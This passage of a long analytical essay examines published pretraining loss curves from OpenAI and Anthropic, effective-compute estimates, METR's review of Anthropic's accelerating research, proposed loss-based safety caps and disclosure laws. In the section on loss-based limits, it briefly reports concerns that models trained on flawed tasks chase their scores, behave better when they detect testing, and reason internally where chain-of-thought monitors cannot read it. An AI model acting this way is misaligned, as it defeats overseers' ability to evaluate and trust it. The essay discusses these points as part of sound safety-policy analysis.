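One reason is that small differences per token compound over a long text. A fall of 0.08 per token adds up to 8 over a hundred tokens, so GPT-4 gives a typical hundred-token passage of OpenAI's code about 3,000 times (e⁸) the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

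The improvement also needn't be spread evenly. A weak model may already predict many of a program's tokens well, such as closing brackets and repeated variable names, because the preceding code nearly determines them. Suppose the whole gain in a 100-token program came from four tokens that decide whether it works. The model's chance of getting each one right would rise 7.4-fold, for instance from 10% to 74%, and its chance of getting all four right would rise from 0.01% to about 30%. This example is invented, and real programs can usually be written correctly in more than one way, but it shows how a model can go from almost always failing to often succeeding while its average loss barely changes.

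Pachocki's most striking example is the maths model. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for over a year. After it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. This is one anecdote, and the new model may also have had better post-training, so it's hard to know how much of the change came from the lower loss.

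Pachocki expects more new capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70. A log-perplexity of 0.693 is a perplexity of 2, so in that range the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. There is no known reason for new abilities to appear at that point. He writes that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

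### The missing floor

Nobody can reliably convert these losses into a multiple of compute, because the irreducible loss, or floor, for OpenAI's code is unknown. Pachocki lists this among the metric's weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*.

The next table gives the multiple of effective compute that would produce the fall in loss under each of three assumed floors. It uses the exponent of 6.5 from the Chinchilla formula.

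| Assumed floor | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the maths model | Maths model to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 4.5 | 74 | 42 |

The maths model could be worth 3 times GPT-4's effective compute, or 74 times. Both multiples assume the same exponent, which comes from different text and doesn't seem to fit OpenAI's figures. The floor must be below 0.76, because a model has already reached that loss. With any such floor, the formula makes GPT-4.5 worth at most about five times GPT-4's compute. But the better of the two estimates for GPT-4.5's training compute is 13 times GPT-4's, before counting two years of improvement in methods. The mismatch may mean that the exponent is wrong for this text, that GPT-4.5 got unusually little out of its compute, or that the two losses are not on quite the same scale.

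Even comparing differences is risky, because the same fall in loss can represent more progress at one point on the scale than at another. Pachocki expects apparent progress to slow as models approach the floor, while each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. A fall from 0.70 to 0.69 could then be a bigger step than a fall from 0.91 to 0.90, but we can't calculate how much bigger without knowing the floor.

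### Better chatbots on a similar base

GPT-5.2's base model is hardly better than GPT-4's, yet even the earlier GPT-5 was far ahead of GPT-4 on the ECI and on METR's time horizons. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply larger.

Kaplan's figures support him. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index.

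Anthropic's models show the same pattern. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.6 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same pretraining loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. This supports Epoch AI's assumption that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on the ECI sped up in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% that October. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat at the time. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points out that, within a few months, developers began using more reinforcement learning, and models began writing out their reasoning and using more compute for each answer. This makes it hard to tell which change caused the speedup.

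One index in that analysis, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. On that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting. If so, the gains that loss doesn't measure are real but uneven, and a user whose work resembles WeirdML would have noticed less of a change.

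Pretraining research may also have advanced while the loss stayed flat. If methods improved at the usual estimate of almost threefold a year, OpenAI could have matched GPT-4's loss in late 2025 with less than a tenth of GPT-4's compute. Much of its progress may have gone into reducing compute this way, but the loss figures alone aren't enough to tell.

### The bend in early 2026

Two days after OpenAI's post, METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It plots log-perplexity against release date and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. The best fit puts the break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, it fell more in the nine months after the break (0.12) than in the over three years between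 GPT-3.5 and the break (0.07).

OpenAI's post covers 13 models, and only some came after the break, so the factor of seven is approximate. The points also aren't all independent. GPT-4o and o1, for example, probably share a base model, so including both adds little evidence for the flat stretch. But the break doesn't depend on OpenAI's unreleased internal model, which METR plotted but left out of the fit.

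One worry is that AI systems have started to speed up pretraining research. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes the steep fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation. It adds, however, that AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models.

gw thinks that METR should have given more weight to a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, around March 2026, it produced a model with the internal name Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 Astra followed five or six months later by gw's reckoning, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four. That leaves enough time for OpenAI to fix its problems with pretraining, apply two years of accumulated research, and scale up on computers it already had. gw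 doesn't claim to know that this is what happened, but calls it the hypothesis to beat.

There is good independent evidence that a chip shortage contributed to the delay. In October 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had started the year with around 500,000 GPUs, and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them. He said that using that many for a single training run for months would have been "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI also needed them to serve users and run experiments. Transformer described the result as a pause in scaling and expected it to end. GPT-6 Astra's cluster was later at least as fast as 250,000 H100s, the type of GPU he had in mind.

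At METR's faster rate, log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. But if much of the fall in 2026 was OpenAI catching up, the longer average may be a better guide. Log-perplexity fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year, and at that rate the same drop would take about a year.

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, extra compute explains the bend, and if they lie well below it, the explanation is better methods or data.

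The sevenfold speedup in OpenAI's loss figures came with no obvious change in how fast capabilities improved, as measured by the ECI. OpenAI's flagships gained about 16 points a year on that index between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* puts the trend for the whole frontier at 16.6 points a year, citing Epoch AI. This is a weak test, because about half of the time between GPT-5 and Astra came before the break and the index is least certain for the newest models. Still, the sevenfold figure is not a measure of how quickly chatbots are improving.

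### Could the chart be misleading?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer to split text into tokens, and GPT-4o and later models used another. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the chart doesn't correct for this. If, for example, the new tokens were 5% longer on average, each would contain 5% more to predict, and a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.956 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of about 0.05, where the chart shows 0.006. An error like this would hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so correcting it would make the flat period less flat. It couldn't produce the bend in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

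The philosopher Toby Ord has raised a more serious doubt, that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI tests its models on code, and developers have been emphasising code more in training. A model trained on more code should predict code better, even if it has improved much less at everything else. Raschka takes the chart as evidence that pretraining is still improving, but he also lists the choice of how much code to train on as a source of future gains.

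Ivanov tested this objection on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He calculated their losses on three collections of text: web pages, code, and miscellaneous data. All the text was newer than the models' training data, so they couldn't have memorised it. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed when he swapped one for another.

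This is somewhat reassuring, but Ivanov's data covers other companies' models. It wouldn't show whether OpenAI increased the share of code much more sharply in early 2026 than these developers did. The simplest check would be for OpenAI to publish the same curve for ordinary prose.

OpenAI also admits that its held-out dataset is small. This matters less when comparing its own models, since they all predict the same text and an unusually easy or hard passage affects all of them. The greater risk is that a small sample of one company's code isn't representative of much else. Mowshowitz thinks an artefact is possible but doubts that it explains the curve, which seems right on the available evidence.

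### A second developer publishes

OpenAI was the first major developer to release its loss figures. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, and he writes that he was "responding in kind". The curve starts with Claude 1 in 2023 and ends with three unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's capability index.

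*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two curves can be compared. Putting them on one chart wouldn't show which company is ahead, because a Claude model with a loss of 0.8 could be better or worse than an OpenAI model with the same loss. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft's AI chief had made the same objection to Pachocki's proposal.

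Pachocki acknowledges the problem and thinks developers could find ways to compare base models if they agreed to be open about them. Measuring error per byte, as Magic did, would remove the effect of different tokens, but developers would still have to agree on which text to use for the measurement.

Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, also wrote that people often overestimate how much compute its models take to train. He disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, including models that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less. That limit is under a quarter of the estimate for Grok-3, which came out in February 2025. The disclosure also makes Ryan Greenblatt's guess of 10²⁷ FLOP for Claude Mythos Preview look doubtful, although that model could be an exception, since McCandlish said only "most".

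### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published the figures as part of an argument about safety. He wants developers to agree on limits they won't cross until they can better understand and monitor what their models do.

He argues for using loss because it has stayed informative while other measures have been replaced. By the time of GPT-4, models were close to the top of the benchmarks used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and giving those early models today's tests would make little sense. He also thinks that new abilities arise mainly in pretraining and that later training draws them out, so a limit on loss could hold back abilities that nobody has thought to test for. The limit would also work the same way whether people or AI systems did the research. This matters to him because he expects that AI could start producing an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts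 that research on monitoring would keep up.

A cap on loss also has an advantage over a cap on training compute, because it would tighten automatically as methods improved. A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, notes that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. McCandlish's disclosure illustrates this. A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would have allowed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

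The Vanguard USA quotes Pachocki as calling for limits "based on perplexity and other measurements", which would stay in force until developers reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He hopes for an industry standard with a first limit and eventually a series of them, but he proposed no number or date for the first.

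Loss has other limitations besides its unknown floor and the difficulty of comparing it between developers. Pachocki concedes that it doesn't correspond to any task people care about and that it misses improvements outside pretraining.

Kaplan thinks missing those improvements is enough to make loss a poor limit on its own. A cap at 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Developers under a cap would probably also do more reinforcement learning. Kaplan worries that this would make models less safe, because flawed training tasks can teach a model to chase its score or misbehave in other ways.

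IT之家 reports some evidence he gives for this concern. Anthropic's larger recent models score better than its smaller ones on an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If more pretraining makes models behave better, capping it could be counterproductive. But Kaplan cautions that models have also become more aware of being tested, so the lower scores might partly reflect better behaviour during tests.

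Developers could also cheat by deliberately raising a model's loss. Ivanov points out that a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur, but could still be arbitrarily capable. A subtler developer could make a model predict a harmless 1% of tokens so badly that the loss on each rose by 10 units. The average would then rise by 0.10, more than the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An auditor would have a good chance of noticing this from the token-by-token losses, but not from the average alone.

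Kaplan would rather combine several safeguards, including benchmarks of the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, tracking of how much AI is speeding up research, and outside auditors based inside the companies. He also suggests that developers wait before using a new frontier model internally to build its successor.

He concedes that a better base model can do more of its reasoning internally, without writing it down where a monitor can read it. Post-training benchmarks might not reveal that, so loss could still be a useful warning sign. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two disagree more about how much weight a limit should give loss than about whether to track it.

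Ivanov tried to estimate how much a cap on loss would slow progress, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. He estimated that among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0.

The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same era. Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%. Ivanov concludes that if the result carries over to OpenAI and its closest competitors, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. He doesn't see this as a reason to reject a cap, since half speed may be a worthwhile slowdown or even the right one.

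The slowdown may be smaller than estimated, for two reasons. First, all 19 models were already reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the gain from adding reasoning. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in less than a year, gaining 22 points on Anthropic's index at practically the same loss, and a cap just below that loss would hardly have slowed it. Second, the estimate covers a period in which developers could improve both pretraining and post-training. If pretraining were capped, they would presumably put more people and compute into post-training, and models with the same loss would improve faster than the ones Ivanov studied.

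## Why do developers decline to give a figure?

The main reason developers give is competition. They also argue that detailed figures could help others build dangerous systems sooner. Developers know how much compute they used, and since at least 2023 the leading companies have had internal ways of measuring how far one model is ahead of another, so ignorance is a poor explanation.

### What OpenAI stopped publishing

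In 2020 OpenAI was willing to state a multiple. It wrote in the abstract of its paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters for every token. The paper also gave the number of layers, the amount of text from each source, the total training compute and the sizes of seven smaller versions.

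In the GPT-4 technical report of March 2023, OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of such large models. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reports that the company also did not disclose the number of chips or the carbon footprint.

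Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He presented safety mostly as a reason for the future, when models would be capable enough to do serious harm. Jakub Pachocki, who published OpenAI's loss figures three years later, told Kahn that GPT-4 was larger than its predecessor and had learned from more data, and that this seemed to be part of why it was more accurate, but he gave no number for either increase.

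### Would a figure help rivals?

There are at least five possible reasons for withholding a figure, and developers have openly given only two of them.

| Possible reason | Has a developer given it? |
|---|---|
| It would help rivals | Yes, OpenAI in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026 |
| It would speed up a dangerous race | Yes, Anthropic in 2026; OpenAI made a related safety argument in 2023 |
| It would set expectations among customers and investors | No, outsiders infer it |
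| Nobody knows the result until training ends | Developers say abilities are hard to predict, but don't offer this as a reason for secrecy |
| There is no agreed quantity | Microsoft's AI chief has objected that loss figures aren't comparable, but this was an argument about standards |

There is good evidence that GPT-3's figures helped rivals. Within two years, AI21 Labs had trained a model with 178 billion parameters and DeepMind one with 280 billion, both on about 300 billion tokens of text, the same as GPT-3. Meta built OPT-175B to match GPT-3's size and performance. The figures were an imperfect guide, since Hoffmann and colleagues then showed that such models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on.

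But those rivals had a whole recipe to copy. They would have learned much less from "67 times the compute of GPT-3", and outsiders arrived at roughly that estimate for GPT-4 anyway. A compute figure reveals more when a rival can compare it with the model's scores, because the rival can then work out how much performance the developer gets from each FLOP and how far behind its own methods are. Pachocki made a similar point in OpenAI's post, writing that publishing loss figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Hindustan Times describes such data as closely guarded trade secrets.

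Developers who release their models' weights have less to protect. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek-V3 can count its parameters, so DeepSeek gave away little by publishing the number. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests that a rough compute figure does little harm to the business even when the model is closed. The company is much more protective of the methods that let it build capable models with so little compute.

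The argument about a race is harder to test. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic made it in November 2026 when explaining why the company had censored an outside report on its rate of progress. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Later that month, OpenAI cited safety as a reason to publish. It decided that the need for shared safety limits outweighed the drawback of informing competitors.

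These positions are compatible, because a loss curve shows how fast a company is progressing but not what methods it uses. The commercial and safety reasons for withholding data are hard to tell apart, though, since they usually justify the same choices. A company worried only about its profits would show sensitive data to an evaluator under confidentiality and hide it from rivals, and so would a company worried only about a race.

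### Expectations, surprises and units

No developer has said that it withholds a multiple to manage expectations, but developers clearly worry about them. Kahn reports that two months before GPT-4's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the rumours about it "a ridiculous thing" and said that people were "begging to be disappointed". Announcing ten times the compute would invite customers to expect ten times the usefulness, but GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the compute, turned out only modestly better.

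The multiples that companies do announce tend to be flattering. Musk gave one for Grok-3, when xAI's large cluster was a selling point. McCandlish's compute ceiling is low, but it makes Anthropic's methods look good. Selective disclosure would produce this pattern, but a few examples can't rule out other explanations.

Developers decline to give a figure before a release partly because, as PYMNTS notes, they often learn what a model can do only after building it. This uncertainty applies less to compute, because a developer has to reserve the chips before training starts. By launch day, it knows how much compute the run took and has tested the finished model.

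The lack of an agreed quantity is also only a partial excuse. It is a good reason not to compare a Claude model's loss with a GPT model's, but OpenAI could still publish the training FLOP of two of its own models so that readers could calculate the ratio.

### How developers measure the gap themselves

The GPT-4 report itself contains a striking example of internal measurement. OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data, by fitting this formula to much smaller models:

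L(C) = a × C^b + c

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller models, where C is training compute and a, b and c are fitted constants. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the irreducible loss. The smaller models used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and reported that it was very accurate. This was a long extrapolation, because with the exponent from the Chinchilla formula, 10,000 times the compute would cut the reducible loss to about a quarter.

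OpenAI published a chart of the fit, but it gave each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Readers could therefore see that GPT-4 used at least 10,000 times as much compute as the small models, but not how much either used. OpenAI also had an estimate of c, the floor that outsiders would need to turn its 2026 loss figures into multiples of effective compute. That 2023 estimate might not fit the newer test text, but the company could presumably make a new one.

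OpenAI forecast GPT-4's success on a subset of the HumanEval programming problems from models trained using at most a thousandth of the compute, but it wrote that some abilities remained hard to predict. For example, larger models had been getting steadily worse at one task until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

Later in 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote multiples into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December as a beta version, called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major breakthrough in methods. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September, required evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools.

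If effective compute rose about 1,300-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, OpenAI's rule would have triggered about ten rounds of evaluation, and Anthropic's about five. A company needs an internal estimate of the multiple to follow either rule. Anthropic's policy proposed estimating it by tracking measures such as loss on a test set.

Both companies have since changed their triggers. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold increase but applied it to performance on automated tests in risky areas, and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. It said that testing every three months would have made its teams prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the doubling rule and applied its framework to every new frontier model released to the public and to internal agents that substantially advance the frontier.

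OpenAI didn't explain the change in terms of effective compute, but reasoning models are a plausible cause. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, so a trigger based on loss would have missed the whole improvement between them.

These commitments are voluntary, and the companies can rewrite them. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson who, when asked about an abandoned promise to define the next risk level in advance, called the 2023 policy "outdated". By 2026 Anthropic was publishing periodic risk reports, and METR was reviewing them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says its evaluators had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its February report.

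Anthropic does publish some comparisons of its own models. In a statement on Claude Opus 4.7, it placed Claude Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above the earlier trend on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That trend was rising by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, which was released later, was only about 1 point above it.

Anthropic also published estimates of how much its progress had sped up. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos figures, shows that these estimates depend heavily on when the faster period is taken to start. If it starts with Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. If it starts with Claude Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or about 4.3 times. The second figure depends almost entirely on the jump between two models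 released two months apart.

### METR's redacted review of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley group, published the fullest outside review of a developer's internal figures, which covered how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

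METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and saw almost everything needed to calculate a multiple. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a summary of what they saw, which included training compute in many areas, the history of algorithmic efficiency, the strength of models in pretraining and reinforcement learning, and test scores for unreleased models. They also conducted about 15 interviews and saw forecasts of a future model's results. These forecasts are further evidence that developers estimate how good a model will be before training ends.

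METR concluded that by October 2026 the rate at which Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks was about double the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate very uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a clearer version, in which Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

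This doesn't mean that Anthropic doubled its compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that the use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress is a much bigger change in effective compute than it sounds. Anthropic's October 2024 policy estimated that the effective compute of the world's best model had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. Fitting two years of that growth into one would mean an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,200-fold, which the policy rounded to 1,000 and called a "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. But METR measured index points against a more recent baseline,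 so its factor of two can't be converted directly into a 1,200-fold increase.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. METR treated this as very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because people put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

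The main estimate has weaknesses too. Anthropic's index favours tasks that are easy to check, and its progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR also gave reasons the estimate might be too low, including the possibility that further automation was already speeding up progress. Adding newer, unreleased models also raised the factor to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had reported in the documentation for Haiku 5.5.

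Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It cut most of the key evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, from METR's full report of about 100 pages. In a few cases, Anthropic considered information too sensitive to show even to METR. METR kept the right to disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

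The policy advocate Nathan Calvin, quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected that the unredacted report contained Anthropic's loss figures. If he was right, Anthropic published some of the redacted material a month later, when Jared Kaplan released the company's loss curve. That would suggest some of the redactions were stricter than necessary, though a loss curve alone doesn't reveal the methods behind it.

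KSL reports that METR's review also compared Anthropic's August risk report with private data and concluded that the public version "overall understates" how much progress was accelerating.

### What the law makes developers reveal

In the European Union, regulators can demand the numbers needed to calculate a multiple. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption. On request, they must give this documentation to national authorities or the AI Office, which supervises such models within the European Commission. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to some documentation, but it need not include training compute. The public gets only a summary of the training data. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

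The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of such models, but a list of names doesn't show how far each one exceeds the threshold.

American law requires less disclosure. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold to define a frontier model. Developers must publish a report when they release such a model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments. Developers don't have to include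 the amount of compute in any of these documents, and they may redact trade secrets if they describe and justify what they removed.

The usual estimate puts GPT-4 above the European threshold and below the Californian one. Many of Anthropic's 2026 models also fall between the two, if McCandlish's ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as the Californian statute's count does. Anthropic would still need a safety framework if it had trained even one model above the Californian threshold, but the law's requirement for a report on each new frontier model wouldn't apply to the smaller ones.

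New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?*, it requires developers to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches. Illinois has passed a bill requiring audits of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. A draft federal bill would also have auditors judge whether those frameworks are adequate. Auditors might need to see compute figures to do that, but wouldn't necessarily publish them.

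Selling shares also forces a company to disclose a great deal, mostly about money. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 runs to about 350 pages. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* puts four numbers in its headline: growth, profit margin, cash and the share of revenue that comes through cloud partners. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, over 14 times that of a year earlier. Revenue has a unit and a true zero, so this is a valid multiple, but it measures growth in sales rather than in compute or power. Even a precise figure for the company's total spending on compute wouldn't show how much went into a particular Claude model.

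Voluntary disclosure has been getting worse. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave companies an average of 58 points out of 100 in 2024 and 40 in its December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Ten of the thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, such as their energy use.

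## What can a forecaster learn from a public comparison?

A forecaster can usually learn less from a public comparison than from the existing trend. A comparison adds information when the speaker names a quantity with a unit and identifies the older model, but executives rarely do both. The table covers six comparisons from 2023 to 2026.

| Comparison | Quantity | Reference | How it turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
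| Rumour: GPT-4 will have 100 trillion parameters | Parameters | GPT-3's 175 billion | Almost certainly false |
| Altman: GPT-5 will be as big a step as GPT-4 was | None | The previous step | Roughly right for task length, wrong for training compute |
| OpenAI Japan: "GPT Next" will be nearly 100 times its predecessors | None | Unclear | Nobody can check it |
| Musk: 10 times the compute in Grok-3's pretraining | Pretraining compute | Grok-2 | Plausible |
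| Musk: Grok-3 is an order of magnitude more capable | None | Grok-2 | Nobody can check it |
| Brockman and Altman: a "generational leap", "much, much, much more capable" | None | Unclear | Astra's score is close to the trend |

### Before GPT-5

In January 2023, two months before its release, GPT-4 was rumoured to have more than 100 trillion parameters, according to Tech Monitor. That would have been about 570 times as many as GPT-3. Sam Altman denied the rumour in an interview, where he also said people were "begging to be disappointed", but he wouldn't discuss the model's real size.

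A forecaster could have doubted the rumour without his help. By the rule of six, a model that used 100 trillion parameters for every token would need 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP just to train on as much text as GPT-3, nine times the later estimate for GPT-4. Training it on the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended the year before would take 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, over 2,000 times the largest training run Epoch AI knows of. A mixture-of-experts model could have needed less compute, but the saving would hardly have been enough to make the rumour plausible.

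Altman's tone would have been a poor guide, though. He was lowering expectations for a model that used about 67 times its predecessor's compute.

Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*, reports that in March 2024 Altman expected the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to equal the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Altman didn't name a quantity, so whether he was right depends on which one we choose. Measured by training compute, he was wrong, since GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5 and therefore less than about 13 times as much as GPT-4. In Epoch AI's comparison of time horizons, the two steps were factors of 36 and 25, or 5.2 and 4.6 doublings, which is close for a forecast made 17 months ahead.

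Many users were disappointed anyway. Tangermann calls the launch "a bit of a dud" in *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6* and reports that some power users called the model a "disaster". Some of the complaints were about the model's colder tone, which no capability score would measure.

The rest may come from the choice of reference model. In Epoch AI's table of scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, has 147 points, and GPT-5, released less than four months later, has 150. So o3 already had about 21 of the 24 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4. Altman's forecast was about the large improvement over GPT-4, but many of the people judging it were presumably comparing GPT-5 with o3, and would have seen only a small one.

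The "100 times" claim came from Tadao Nagasaki, the head of OpenAI Japan, at a business conference in September 2024. He showed a bar chart titled "OpenAI Vision", on which the bar for a future model called GPT Next was much taller than those for GPT-3 and GPT-4. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s lead Japan exec teases ‘GPT Next’* quotes a machine translation of him saying that the model "will evolve nearly 100 times based on past achievements".

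Journalists interpreted the unspecified quantity differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* (2024) describes a hundredfold increase in performance. DailyAI's *OpenAI Japan CEO talks about “GPT Next”* (2024) has "100x more power" in its headline and suggests that the slide may have referred to processing power, but cautions that it is nearly impossible to tell what Nagasaki was quantifying.

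OpenAI then said the name was a placeholder and the graph only illustrative. The Decoder doubted this because Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, had shown a similar picture at the company's Build conference in May. Both pictures suggested a much stronger OpenAI model by the end of 2024.

The date proved more accurate than the "100 times" figure. OpenAI released the full version of o1 that December, and it scores about 17 points above GPT-4 on the ECI, the same gap as between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A forecaster who ignored the figure and expected a much better model by the end of the year would have done well.

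### Musk's two tens, and Astra

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* quotes Musk as saying before the launch, "Pretraining is now complete with 10X more compute than Grok 2." The claim is unusually clear because it specifies the quantity, the training stage and the reference model. Epoch AI's estimates imply a factor of 15, which may include training after pretraining.

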